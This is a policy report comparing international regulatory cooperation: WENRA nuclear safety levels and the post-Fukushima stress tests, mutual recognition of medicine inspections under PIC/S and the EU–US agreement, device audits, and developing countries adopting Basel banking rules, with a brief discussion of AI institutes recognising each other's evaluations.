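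The work took much more time and staff than the members expected. They credited their progress to commitment, voluntary cooperation and mutual trust. This is their own assessment of the project, but the rewritten national rules are public.

### One level in Belgium

Belgium had built its plants to American rules. Its requirements were binding, but most appeared in each reactor's safety report, which the public could not read. Belgium therefore scored well on practice but badly on written rules. The government called this use of safety reports a weakness in the explanatory report to Service public fédéral Intérieur's *Arrêté royal portant prescriptions de sûreté des installations nucléaires* (2011), a royal decree.

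One of the reference levels concerns probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), the kind of accident estimate that the EPR regulators compared. Level 1 of a PSA covers damage to the reactor core, and level 2 covers the radioactive material that would then escape. The current edition of the reference levels, WENRA (2021), requires "a specific PSA" covering both levels for every plant design. Article 29 of the Belgian decree made the requirement law in November 2011. It required operators to include fires and floods inside the plant, and allowed them to use one reactor to represent several similar ones at level 2.

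In February 2013 the Belgian authorities ordered a level 2 study of internal flooding. The engineering firm Tractebel carried it out, and two of its staff reported the results in *Internal Flooding Level 2 PSA in Belgium* (Yu and Dejardin, 2016). Floods inside the plant would damage the core only about 1% as often as other internal faults. But if one did, the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) would fail in 70% of cases, compared with 53% for the other faults, because water could disable valves and cooling systems and make it harder for staff to respond. Yu and Dejardin suggested that operators practise for floods on a simulator.

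A sentence that foreign officials agreed on had thus led to a specific recommendation for a control room. Belgium was carrying out the agreement in good faith, but about ten years passed between the publication of the first levels and that of the study's results. Tractebel belongs to Engie, the group that owns the operator of Belgium's reactors, so the analysis was not independent of the industry.

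### The stress tests

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Two weeks later the European Council, the meeting of EU heads of government, asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. WENRA drafted the specification for the review in April. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which advises the European Commission, agreed the final version with the Commission in late May.

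The specification covered earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, then the loss of electricity and cooling water, and finally the management of a severe accident. Operators had to work out how much a plant could withstand beyond the conditions its designers had assumed. This margin could be small even if the plant met every rule. A hypothetical plant that is protected against a 5-metre flood, and whose emergency generators would stop working at 6 metres, has a margin of 1 metre. If the generators then fail and the fuel would start to melt after ten hours, the staff have that long to connect a portable generator.

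Regulators used their own legal powers to get the answers. On 5 May, before the EU had settled the final text, ASN's *Resolution no. 2011-DC-2013* (2011) ordered the French operator EDF to assess its plants. Operators across Europe submitted their reports by the end of October, and national regulators reviewed these and completed their own by the end of December.

The peer review ran from January to April 2012 and covered 17 countries: 14 EU members with operating reactors, Lithuania, Switzerland and Ukraine. About 80 specialists from regulators across Europe and the Commission took part. They first compared the countries subject by subject in Luxembourg, where each country answered written questions. Mixed teams then visited every country and one plant in each.

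ENSREG approved the review in April 2012. The review found no technical reason to close any plant but recommended common guidance on natural hazards, a full safety review of every plant at least every ten years, quick work to protect containments, and better defences against extreme natural events.

### What the reviewers found and operators built

The Commission gave these figures in October 2012 for the 145 EU reactors that the tests had covered:

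| Finding | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Earthquake risk not calculated by current standards | 54 |
| Flood risk not calculated by current standards | 62 |
| Earthquake instruments missing or in need of improvement | 121 |
| Emergency equipment not stored where it would survive widespread destruction | 81 |
| No filtered vent to release pressure from the containment | 32 |
| No backup control room | 24 |

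The first two rows show that the calculations were out of date, and some of those reactors may have been strong enough anyway. The other rows describe missing or badly placed equipment. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost €30m to €200m per reactor, or €10bn to €25bn in total.

Countries published action plans at the end of 2012, and ENSREG reviewed them in 2013 and again in 2015. The resulting work included a wall at the Belgian plant at Tihange. The plant had been designed for a flood of the Meuse that might occur every few hundred years, and its operator built the wall against a much rarer one. Spain fitted filtered vents and set up a national centre that can send emergency equipment to any of its plants. France equipped each reactor with a large diesel generator that can survive extreme events, and EDF formed a rapid-response force to bring pumps, generators and staff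 to a damaged site within 24 hours.

The new equipment is good evidence that the peer review had an effect, but national regulators would have ordered some of it after Fukushima anyway. The review made it harder for a regulator to ignore a measure that its neighbours considered necessary.

### What the tests left out

Environmental groups thought the tests were too narrow. Greenpeace (2021) repeated this criticism ten years after the accident, in a study built on critiques from 2012, 2013 and 2015. One complaint was that the tests left out deliberate attacks. The energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, had wanted to include terrorism, but several governments and regulators objected that security was secret and partly outside the regulators' remit. A separate group of officials studied security and published only general conclusions.

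The compromise also left out a direct analysis of an aircraft hitting a reactor. The regulators replied that operators had to consider the loss of power and cooling whatever the cause, which would include a crash. This is a reasonable answer for those two effects, but it leaves open whether a building would withstand the impact and burning fuel. A fuller assessment was possible, since Belgium added aircraft and other man-made threats to its own tests.

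The war in Ukraine has since severely tested the regulators' argument. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, and it has repeatedly lost all outside power and depended on its emergency generators. Studying the loss of power regardless of who caused it was clearly useful, but no such analysis could prepare the staff to run a plant under military occupation.

Emergency planning outside the plant, including how to evacuate a city, was also missing. The regulators replied that this was the responsibility of the police, health services and local authorities. This was often legally correct, but people living near a reactor would still want to know whether the plans worked. The Commission later paid for a separate study.

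Critics also objected that the operators had assessed their own plants, in five months, and could rely on engineering judgement where they had no calculation. The regulators answered that operators know their plants best and are legally responsible for safety, and that two other groups of officials checked the work. Belgium's regulator, FANC, went further with its smaller nuclear sites by reviewing each operator's method in advance and prescribing a common table of contents, as described in its *Rapport national d'avancement pour les établissements de classe I* (2012). Still, the foreign reviewers mostly read reports and asked questions, so they would have struggled to find an error that both the operator and its regulator had missed.

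The reviewers also could not close a plant. EU governments had agreed in 2007 that decisions on safety "remain solely with the operators and national authorities" (text reproduced by Parlementaire Monitor). In its January 2012 opinion, ASN (2012) required no immediate shutdowns but made continued operation conditional on strengthening the plants. National requirements could still influence closures. Sweden's regulator ordered an independent cooling system for every reactor that would operate after 2020, and owners closed four older reactors by then, partly because low electricity prices made the investment unattractive.

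The regulators have found delay the hardest criticism to answer. The Commission wanted most improvements in place by 2015. EDF was supposed to have its new generators working by the end of 2018, but the French regulator extended the deadline by up to two years after construction problems. Work on the rest of France's extra protection will continue into the 2030s because EDF is fitting it during each reactor's ten-yearly review. The regulator argued, correctly, that installing temporary equipment first had reduced the risk, but the permanent protection is taking about twenty years.

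### New levels after Fukushima

WENRA used the stress tests to revise its reference levels, adding a topic on natural hazards and significantly changing several others (WENRA, 2014). Joint Project (2023), an alliance of environmental groups and researchers, put the 2014 total at 342 levels. The 17 members that agreed to the revised levels had 136 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*.

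Plants now have to withstand any natural event expected more than once in 10,000 years. Over 40 years of operation, a plant would have roughly a 0.4% chance of facing a worse event. Every plant must also withstand ground shaking of at least a tenth of the force of gravity, even where earthquakes are very rare. The stress tests had found dozens of reactors whose owners had not calculated the risks on this basis.

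The 2020 edition, published in February 2021, added hazards of human origin, such as accidental aircraft crashes and explosions. It also covers leadership and obsolete equipment, but still excludes security and malicious acts. WENRA's *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026) counts 362 levels in 19 issues. The countries supplied the report's figures on national rules, and the members have not finished checking them. WENRA counts only published rules, so it leaves out drafts still before a country's parliament.

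Checking plants takes even longer. In 2017, WENRA began planning how to compare the use of the 2014 levels at power stations. It published its summary report in November 2023 (WENRA, 2023), nine years after it agreed on the levels.

### From voluntary practice to law

In 2006 a European Commission official argued that Europe could do better than WENRA's method of comparing national rules, while the industry supported WENRA's approach, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Imperfect harmony*. Governments had already rejected the Commission's first attempt at common nuclear safety laws. In 2009 they accepted a more modest directive, whose preamble described building on WENRA's reference levels as useful (European Union, 2009), but the levels did not become EU law.

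The stress tests made governments willing to go further, and in July 2014 they amended the directive to require a peer review of one safety topic at least every six years. Each country assesses its own installations, has the others review its assessment, and publishes a plan to deal with the findings. The directive also requires a full safety review of every installation at least every ten years, as the stress-test reviewers had recommended. A country that has a serious accident must invite an international review without undue delay. The Commission had wanted the power to arrange follow-up missions to countries that lagged behind, but governments left this out of the amendment.

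The first topical review started in 2017 and covered ageing, which affects the steel, concrete, cables and buried pipes of old reactors. The reviewers found no major weakness in how power stations managed ageing, but found that it was managed less systematically at research reactors. WENRA then used the results in its 2020 safety levels.

The latest topical review is on fire protection. Countries submitted their assessments in 2023, and foreign specialists examined them in 2024. The review covered how operators prevent, detect and put out fires, and how they keep them from spreading between rooms. It included reactors, fuel factories, waste stores and plants being dismantled. Countries chose representative installations instead of assessing every one, which made the work manageable but could leave an unusual site unexamined. The next review must start by 2029.

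EU law now requires countries to undergo reviews and respond to them, though it does not oblige a regulator to accept a particular recommendation. Financial Stability Board members must also undergo peer reviews, but under a commitment between authorities rather than EU law. WENRA has remained informal, which has allowed Britain to stay a member after leaving the EU. The head of Britain's nuclear regulator chaired the association from 2023 to 2025.

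### The conditions the mechanism relied on

Every regulator could order its own operators to analyse a plant and then change it. The foreign reviewers did not need this power because they could advise the regulator that did have it. Under this arrangement, a country could also proceed slowly without losing its place in the network.

The regulators also started from the IAEA standards, which gave them a common vocabulary. WENRA broke these standards down into requirements that an official could check against another country's rules. Even then, the panels needed many months to agree on what counted as a match.

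Outside events created the pressure to act. Enlargement gave EU governments a reason to ask applicant countries difficult questions, which the applicants had reason to answer. The Fukushima accident led heads of government to demand a review of their own plants. Voluntary grading continued between these events, but it was slow and missed its deadline.

Operators could not move their plants to a country with laxer rules, and there were few enough sites for regulators to know each one well. A serious accident anywhere in Europe would have harmed neighbouring countries and the reputation of every other operator, so regulators and companies had reason to care about standards abroad.

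Members had to be willing to show foreign colleagues their weaknesses and publish many of them. This was easier because the grades led to a plan for improvement rather than a penalty or a league table.

Finally, reactors run for decades and their basic design changes little, so findings from 2012 still applied to the same reactors years later. Operators could also use temporary pumps and generators while they built permanent protection.

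## Relying on another regulator's inspections

European nuclear regulators reviewed one another's work, but each still inspected the plants in its own country. A medicine factory may supply dozens of countries, and each has a reason to inspect it for good manufacturing practice, the rules on matters such as cleanliness, record-keeping and the testing of each batch. Much of this work overlaps, so medicines regulators use one another's inspections, sometimes in place of their own. This saves visits, but a mistake by one inspectorate can affect patients in every country that relied on it.

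### Five degrees of trust

When a country imports tablets from a foreign factory, its regulator can use the work of the factory's local regulator in five ways. The table lists them in order of the trust they require, from least to most.

| Step | What the importing regulator does | Who answers for a wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging reports | Reads the local regulator's report, then decides whether to visit | The importing regulator, which was free to ignore the report |
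| Joint inspection | Visits together with the local regulator | Each regulator, for the conclusion it drew |
| Reliance | Accepts the factory on the strength of the local inspection, after checking the documents | The importing regulator, which chose not to visit |
| One-way recognition | Treats the other country's inspections or tests as equal to its own, and gets nothing in return | The local regulator for the work itself, and the importing country for trusting it |
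| Mutual recognition | Does the same under an agreement that binds both sides | The local regulator for the inspection, and the importing regulator for having recognised it |

The manufacturer is responsible for its medicine at every step, so the last column covers only the regulators. The importing regulator never hands over all responsibility, because it can stop the sale of a dangerous medicine at any step.

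Since leaving the EU's single market in 2021, Britain has accepted batch tests done in the EU, but the EU generally requires new tests on medicines that arrive from Britain. EU members trust one another's medicines authorities. Under the *EU/EEA Programme for Maintenance of Equivalence in Supervision of Good Manufacturing Practice* (2024), a new member's authority counts as equivalent to all the others once the European Commission has assessed it.

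### A treaty that could not grow

In October 1970, ten members of the European Free Trade Association concluded the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, a treaty on the mutual recognition of factory inspections. It took effect the following May. Graberg (2011), in *Inside PIC/S*, called it the first agreement of its kind. Eight more countries joined later, including West Germany, France and Italy.

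By the early 1990s, many parties to the convention were also in the European Community, which negotiates trade agreements as a bloc. Pharmexcil, India's export council for medicines, explains that these countries could not make agreements with new applicants because the European Commission was not a party to the convention. Australia was the last country to join, in January 1993. The network's account of its strategic development now calls the conflict with European law "alleged", but the conflict stopped the treaty from growing.

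On 2 November 1995 the members created the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) alongside the convention. Its members are agencies rather than states, and it is non-binding. Under PIC/S's *Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2019), members choose whether to share inspection reports, leave trade secrets out of those they share, and need not accept one another's conclusions. However, they must warn the others immediately if they find a medicine that poses a serious and imminent danger to the public.

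The scheme involved much weaker commitments than the treaty, so it could admit many more countries. It now has more than three times as many members as the treaty ever had.

### How a new inspectorate gets in

IOSCO, the securities regulators' organisation, checks whether an applicant has the legal powers to help other regulators, while PIC/S also watches the applicant's staff at work. Under PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025), an applicant pays 24,000 Swiss francs and describes its inspection system against a checklist of 78 indicators. Officials from member agencies study its laws and procedures. A team then visits and watches the applicant's inspectors carry out at least two factory inspections.

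The team reports what needs correcting, and the applicant has to produce a plan with dates. Every member must consent to the applicant's entry. The process should take no more than six years, and members reassess one another regularly afterwards. If two members have already assessed the applicant in the past five years, the committee can use their reports instead of a visit.

Jordan's regulator completed its application in January 2021, had its assessment visit in April 2025 and became the 57th member on 1 January 2026, according to PIC/S's *Revision of the PIC Scheme* (2026). Assessors can save time by combining visits. In February 2023 a single team assessed Bulgaria's inspectorate for PIC/S, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Canada, which has its own recognition agreement with the EU.

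### Checking a factory from a desk

PIC/S does not require its members to skip inspections, so its *GMP Inspection Reliance* (2018) explains when a regulator reasonably can. The importing country's regulator first confirms that the local regulator is a PIC/S member or has passed a similar assessment. It then obtains the factory's certificate or latest inspection report, usually from the manufacturer, and asks what has changed since the inspection, such as the owner, key staff or products.

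If the papers are in order, the importing regulator normally does not visit the factory. A visit may be necessary if the factory withholds information, if another regulator has rejected part of the site, or if the report does not cover the product being imported. For example, a factory that made only tablets when the local inspectors came may since have added injections, which have to be sterile, and the old report would not help the regulator assess the new production line. The regulator records its reasons whether or not it visits, and reconsiders the decision regularly, for instance every year.

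Reliance is the more common route because recognition agreements take years of legal work. ISPE's *The "PIC/S GMP Inspection Reliance Initiative"* says that most countries lack the resources or the will to negotiate them. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, warned in its position paper *Advancing GMP inspection reliance from pilots to practice* (2026) that regulators without a clear legal basis may also find it difficult to use foreign inspection results, but urged them not to wait for ideal laws. The federation's members would benefit from fewer inspections. On 2 November 2026 the network adopted a revised founding text that puts more emphasis on reliance but is still non-binding.

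### The EU and the United States: the first attempt

In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's factory inspections as part of a trade agreement that also covered products such as telecommunications equipment and pleasure boats. According to MD+DI, American trade officials had said the agreement would save exporters up to 10% of the cost of delivering goods to Europe.

The FDA had three years from December 1998 to judge whether the inspection systems of all 15 EU countries were equivalent to its own, but it never finished. *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the work in difficulty after eight months. The agreement listed about 30 criteria, from legal powers to the training of inspectors, but the FDA had no method for applying them and had not decided which features of its own system a foreign one must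 share. It expected to need about $10m and 125 staff-years by 2002. The US and the EU also defined good manufacturing practice differently, and settled this by keeping both definitions in the agreement.

The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* set a fairly reasonable test. Regulatory systems had to be "sufficiently comparable" for inspection reports to be useful, but their procedures could differ. Proving this for 15 countries was harder. The FDA also planned to make all its final judgements at the end of the three years, so no country could start early and show that the arrangement worked.

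Pharmaceutical Technology gives two further reasons. Both sides worried about protecting companies' confidential information. The FDA also doubted that every national authority in the EU was competent, and this doubt grew when ten more countries joined in 2004. The EU had negotiated as one bloc, but the FDA would have had to trust each country's inspectors, including the weakest.

### The second attempt

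In 2012, Congress gave the FDA clearer legal authority to recognise foreign inspections. According to FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)*, the foreign authority must be capable of conducting inspections that meet American requirements. This test is narrower than asking whether two whole regulatory systems are equivalent. USTR's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* reflects the change, with the EU making an "equivalence assessment" and the United States a "capability assessment".

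The FDA also gathered evidence with less effort by observing audits that EU officials were already conducting of one another's inspectorates. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that FDA experts began attending these audits in 2014. They observed audits of all 28 inspectorates. The FDA then obtained confidentiality commitments from each one. These mattered because trade secrets in inspection reports were still a major obstacle in February 2017 (RAPS, 2017). The EU also assessed the FDA and confirmed its capability in June 2017.

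Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with a small group of EU countries, including France, Italy and Spain. The FDA added others as it became satisfied with them, and EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) dates the last addition, Slovakia, to 11 July 2019. From that day EU importers could also stop retesting medicines made and tested in the United States, as long as each batch came with the manufacturer's certificate.

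The agreement took 21 years to cover ordinary human medicines in every EU country. It still excludes blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and the two sides have not yet decided whether to add vaccines.

### How many inspections it saved

By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports, according to Abdoo, who was a senior official there. European inspectors had made 29 visits at the FDA's request, and the FDA had made 14 at theirs. According to the FDA's annual report for 2019, quoted in *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU*, reliance had cut routine surveillance inspections there by 25%. In the 2024 fiscal year the FDA counted a record 198 inspections by recognition partners, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy unconnected with the agency. That figure may include inspections by Britain and Switzerland, which now also have agreements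 with the FDA.

These figures measure saved effort and do not show whether medicines became safer. Abdoo himself cited a review by the US National Academies that found a surprising lack of data on how well such agreements work.

BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* reported that the FDA hoped to move inspectors from Europe's more than 1,000 registered drug plants to plants in countries such as China and India. In fiscal year 2024, 62% of its drug quality inspections were abroad, its highest share so far, which is consistent with that aim. But GAO found that the FDA made only 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019, partly because it was short of investigators. Some of the inspector time saved by relying on European inspections has probably made up for that shortage.

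The FDA still inspects factories in Europe. Both sides can visit a factory in exceptional cases, and *Despite MRA*, an article for drug manufacturers, points out that either side may decline the other's inspection document in specific circumstances.

The arrangement has recently widened. Since 1 October 2025, EU authorities have been able to use FDA inspections of factories outside the United States, for example in India. They decide case by case whether to do so, and may postpone a visit otherwise required while they consider an application. On 29 May 2026, the FDA finished assessing the EU's inspectorates for veterinary medicines, three years after accepting the first 16.

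### One audit for five device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets makers of medical devices satisfy several regulators with one audit. The FDA had earlier tried accepting reports from outside auditors, but few companies volunteered. According to Rimsys, a software vendor, this was because they would have had to pay for an inspection that the FDA did for free. In 2012 the forum of medical-device regulators set up a group to design a common system, and the program ran as a pilot from 2014 to 2016.

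The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States participate. A manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised. The auditor checks how the company controls quality against an international standard (ISO 13485) and the extra requirements of each country where the company wants to sell, then writes one report for all of those countries. FDA training material emphasises that each country then decides how it will use the result.

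Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices, according to SimplerQMS's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. This gives companies a reason to pay for it, which the earlier American experiment did not. The FDA accepts the report in place of a routine inspection. *Medical Device Single Audit Program*, a consultancy's guide, lists exceptions that include inspections prompted by a suspected problem, follow-up visits and inspections for approving the riskiest devices. According to *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*, Japan may waive its own on-site audit, and the EU only observes. In 2024 the FDA decided that from February 2026 it would base its own quality rules for device makers on the same ISO standard, which brings American requirements closer to what the auditors already check.

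The companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor has some reason to be lenient. The regulators protect against this mainly through their power to decide which organisations may do the work and to send their own inspectors when something looks wrong. A regulator that relies on a poor report is still responsible for the decision it makes under its own law.

### Sharing reviews of new medicines

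Regulators also share the work of judging new medicines, though each still makes its own decision on approval. In Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, a company submits a cancer drug to several agencies at about the same time, and they discuss the evidence while reviewing it. Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain divide up assessments of other medicines through the Access Consortium. Britain joined in time to begin work in January 2021, according to *MHRA joins Consortium of Regulators*.

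The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines authorities and publishes a list of those that meet its criteria. In 2025 it added the Canadian, Japanese and British authorities. An agency with few reviewers can rely on a listed authority's decision without first auditing that authority itself.

### What one missed fault costs

Suppose five countries import medicines from the same 100 factories. If each country's regulator inspects every factory, the regulators make 500 visits. If they recognise one another's inspections, 100 visits are enough.

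Now suppose that one factory has a serious fault, that any single inspection has a 10% chance of missing it, and that the factory supplies 200,000 patients in each country. (These figures are invented.) If the five regulators inspect separately and don't share findings, a regulator that misses the fault exposes its own 200,000 patients. Under recognition, one missed fault exposes all 1 million. The average number of patients exposed is 100,000 either way, but recognition concentrates the harm in one large failure.

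Five separate visits protect patients better if regulators warn one another, as PIC/S members must do about serious dangers, because the fault then goes undetected only if all five miss it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of this is 1 in 100,000, and the average number of patients exposed falls to ten. Regulators give up that protection when they recognize one another's inspections instead. In practice the loss is smaller, since inspectors who follow the same guide tend to overlook the same things, and a factory can show the same forged records to all five.

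Regulators can recover much of the lost protection by having a second regulator visit each factory. The chance of missing the fault then drops to 1 in 100 and the average number exposed to 10,000. This takes 200 visits, still 300 fewer than before. They could reduce the number of visits further by making second visits only to factories with a poor record or a risky process.

Recognition also takes work at the start. If each of the five regulators assesses the other four separately, that takes 20 assessments. Joint assessments, like the one in Bulgaria, could cut the number to five.

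### The proposal for AI institutes

In *Safer together*, The Future Society suggested that the network of AI institutes could adopt mutual recognition of safety evaluations. A model that one institute had tested would gain credibility with all the others. Developers would avoid repeated tests and the associated paperwork, and institutes would save staff and money.

The article covers the idea in only one short paragraph, which doesn't say how an institute would earn recognition or whether the others would have to accept its results. The word "credibility" suggests something closer to reliance than to the EU–US agreement, since each institute could presumably still run its own tests.

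The same article proposed that institutes specialise, which would make them more dependent on one another. It warned that relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could be very damaging, because political changes might end the cooperation. In 2026 the US government asked developers to withhold some models from Britain, and any institute that relied on British tests would have had no results for those models.

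Medicines regulators would probably start with regular joint tests, like the one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which require less trust than relying on another institute's results. Joint tests could show which institutes reach the same findings before any of them skips its own test.

### What recognition depended on

Regulators observed inspectors at work before relying on them. PIC/S accompanies an applicant's staff on factory inspections, and the FDA observed audits of all 28 EU inspectorates. The first EU–US attempt at mutual reliance stalled before the FDA had decided how to evaluate what it would observe.

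The regulators also broadly agreed on what an inspection should check. PIC/S members use a common guide. The American and European rules differ, but each side could ask whether the other's inspectors would detect a breach of its own requirements.

Each regulator could inspect factories in its own country and compel them to correct faults. Many also needed a law allowing them to use foreign inspections and a secure way to handle the trade secrets in inspection reports.

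Both sides were short of inspectors, and the exchange let them easily save staff time by cutting duplicate visits to well-run factories in Europe and the United States. Companies also wanted fewer inspections, so industry mostly supported the change.

A medicine factory changes slowly enough that last year's inspection is still useful, and a regulator relying on it can ask what has changed since. If the inspection report proves wrong, that regulator can visit the factory, stop imports and recall the medicine, although patients may already have taken some of it.

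## Countries that apply rules they did not write

Medicines inspectorates that rely on one another have agreed on what an inspection should check, but many countries apply international rules they had no part in writing. The Basel Committee has members from only 28 jurisdictions, yet countries all over the world use its capital rules for banks. Most governments will probably be in a similar position with frontier AI, since they host no leading developer and will receive models that someone else has tested.

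### Between choice and coercion

A rule-taker is a country that applies a standard it had little or no part in writing. How freely it does so depends on what would happen if it refused. A regulator that copies a foreign reporting form because it likes the design has adopted it freely, since it could drop the form without consequence. A government that passes a banking law because an IMF loan depends on it is coerced. Most rule-takers are somewhere between these extremes. Nobody orders them to adopt the standard, but foreign investors, banks and regulators may trust them less if they don't.

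*The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. All used some version of the Committee's capital rules, with 60 using the main parts of Basel III, 10 using Basel II and 30 still using Basel I. Of the 100, 23 follow European Union law. Twenty of these are EU members, which vote on the laws that put the Basel text into effect. The other three, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, apply EU banking law without a vote, so rich countries can also end up applying rules they did not write. Outside this group, 37 of 77 jurisdictions used Basel III. Jurisdictions that used Basel III seldom used all of it. Only 16 of the 100 had adopted its minimum ratio of capital to total assets, one of the simplest parts.

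The figures for medicines and securities are a rougher guide. The ICH's 43 observers do not have to apply its guidelines, and a regulator with no formal status in the ICH may follow them anyway. Some of the 131 signatories of IOSCO's memorandum already had the legal powers it requires, so fewer than 131 changed their statutes to sign.

### Why regulators adopt Basel rules

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones 2020). Emily Jones, a political economist at Oxford, and her co-authors studied ten poorer countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a central bank. They interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts. Reducing financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the newer Basel rules. Outside pressure was a major cause in only two of the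 11 cases, the West African union and Angola.

The IMF and the World Bank influence adoption through loans, assessments and advice. Pakistan adopted Basel I in 1997 under the conditions of IMF and World Bank lending programmes, and the IMF strongly encouraged West Africa's central bank to adopt Basel II and III. The two institutions' regular assessments are supposed to cover only the simpler *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*, but *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) found that assessors encouraged some countries to adopt the newer capital rules and warned others against haste.

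Governments also want to impress investors. According to VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018), politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya promoted the rules because they hoped to turn their countries into financial centres.

Firms that need approval abroad also benefit when their home regulator adopts international rules. A bank that wants to open a foreign branch must convince the authorities there that its own supervisor is competent, and Nigeria's large banks welcomed Basel II partly for this reason. Angola's banks needed foreign "correspondent" banks to make international payments, and they risked losing these services if their regulation looked weak. A drug company that sells in Europe must prepare its application in the ICH's format, so it saves work if its home regulator accepts that format too.

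Regulators care about their standing among their peers. Beck and colleagues report that officials who acknowledge the flaws of Basel II and III still often call them "the gold standard". In Bolivia, regulators with close ties to foreign colleagues wrote even the most advanced parts of Basel II into a 2013 law. The left-wing government then added interest-rate caps and lending targets to the same law.

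Training also usually reinforces the existing standards. The IMF and the World Bank train many of the supervisors in poorer countries. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, has the core task of helping countries implement global standards and does little to help them shape those standards.

Finally, copying a rule is easier than writing one. A supervisor with few specialists can save months of work this way, and does not have to explain to a minister why the national version differs from "best practice". Pakistan's central bank followed the Basel II text almost word for word, including detailed instructions for derivatives that barely existed in the country. The bank was also enthusiastic about the rules, so a shortage of staff was probably not its only reason.

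### Pakistan, Ethiopia and rules on paper

Jones counted how many of 18 components of Basel II and III each of the 11 cases had adopted by January 2019:

| Response | Cases and number of components |
|---|---|
| Ambitious, with at least one of the more complex parts | Pakistan 14, Rwanda 10, West African union 10, Ghana 8 |
| Selective, with simpler parts only | Tanzania 8, Kenya 7, Bolivia 5 |
| On paper, with little enforcement | Nigeria 6, Angola 5, Vietnam 3 |
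| None | Ethiopia 0 |

In Pakistan, support for the rules came first from the IMF and the World Bank, then from the central bank, and later from domestic banks. After the IMF and the World Bank had pushed through Basel I, politicians appointed former officials of these institutions to senior posts at the central bank. The central bank published a plan for Basel II less than a year after the Committee had agreed the text, although domestic banks objected to the cost. By about 2008 the banks had paid for the new systems and wanted to protect their reputation abroad, where they had branches from London to the Gulf, so they now pressed for Basel III. Natalya Naqvi, who wrote the chapter on Pakistan, concluded from official assessments and interviews that enforcement had been largely genuine since the mid-2000s.

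Ethiopia still used a simplified Basel I when Toni Weis studied it for the same book. The law barred foreign banks, and one state-owned bank held about two-thirds of the commercial banks' assets. The government wanted to steer credit towards industry and infrastructure, as several East Asian countries had done. Its central bank considered Basel II in 2009 and rejected it. The banks' average capital ratio was still between 15% and 20%, well above the 8% minimum. But the wider policy left the banking system tiny and isolated, and private firms found it harder to get credit than firms elsewhere in the region.

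Angola and Vietnam adopted rules without enforcing them because their governments wanted a good reputation abroad but feared the effects at home. Angolan politicians used banks to lend to their allies. Vietnamese officials worried that strict enforcement would expose weak banks and start a run on them. Nigeria's regulators had a similar fear about their smaller banks. Counts of adoption therefore overstate how much the rules have changed what banks do.

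### What borrowed rules save and cost

Jones reports that experts widely regard the simpler texts, Basel I and the Core Principles, as useful for poorer countries. These texts give a small agency a tested starting point and give supervisors in different countries a common vocabulary. Vietnam's regulators wanted that vocabulary when foreign banks began to arrive.

The later rules are harder to defend for countries with simple banks. Under the standard version of Basel II, for example, a bank's capital for a company loan depends on the borrower's credit rating. A $100 loan needs $1.60 of capital if the company has the best rating (a risk weight of 20%) and $8 if it is unrated (a weight of 100%). In a country without rating agencies, nearly every company is unrated, so banks hold the same $8 that Basel I required, even though the supervisor now applies a much more complicated rule.

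Beck and colleagues add that the rules deal at length with risks that matter little in such countries, such as losses on derivatives, and may neglect larger ones, such as sudden outflows of foreign money or a fall in the price of a main export. The rules can also discourage loans to small businesses. Implementing them takes scarce staff away from ordinary supervision, and banks can often hire away the best of those staff with higher pay.

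Most countries adapt the rules. Hohl and colleagues found that 97 of the 100 jurisdictions they studied had changed the capital rules, and 18 of the 60 with Basel III had set higher minimum ratios than the Committee's. The Philippines changed its risk weights to avoid discouraging banks from lending to small firms. But adapting a long text takes specialists. Poorer countries also sometimes take on burdens that Committee members spare their own smaller banks. Many members apply the full rules only to banks with more than about $20bn to $30bn of assets, while Pakistan gave its small banks no exemption.

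Rule-taking also raises a problem of consent. When a Basel member changes its law, its officials have at least taken part in the negotiations, but a rule-taker's parliament receives a text that nobody from the country negotiated, often with a warning that investors will notice any departure from it.

Going without strong rules is also risky. *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries*, from the British research programme DEGRP, cites Stephany Griffith-Jones and Ricardo Gottschalk's view that too few rules invite crises, while adopting rules aggressively leaves finance little room to support growth. Borrowing the basic rules is therefore worthwhile, but the benefit of borrowing the complex ones is doubtful unless a country has large international banks.

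### Seats, observers and regional groups

The 2007–2009 crisis discredited the small group of countries that had written the rules. In 2009 the Basel Committee admitted ten emerging economies from the G20, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Its members account for 90% of the world's banking assets, according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Most countries are still outside the Committee, but most of them have small banking systems.

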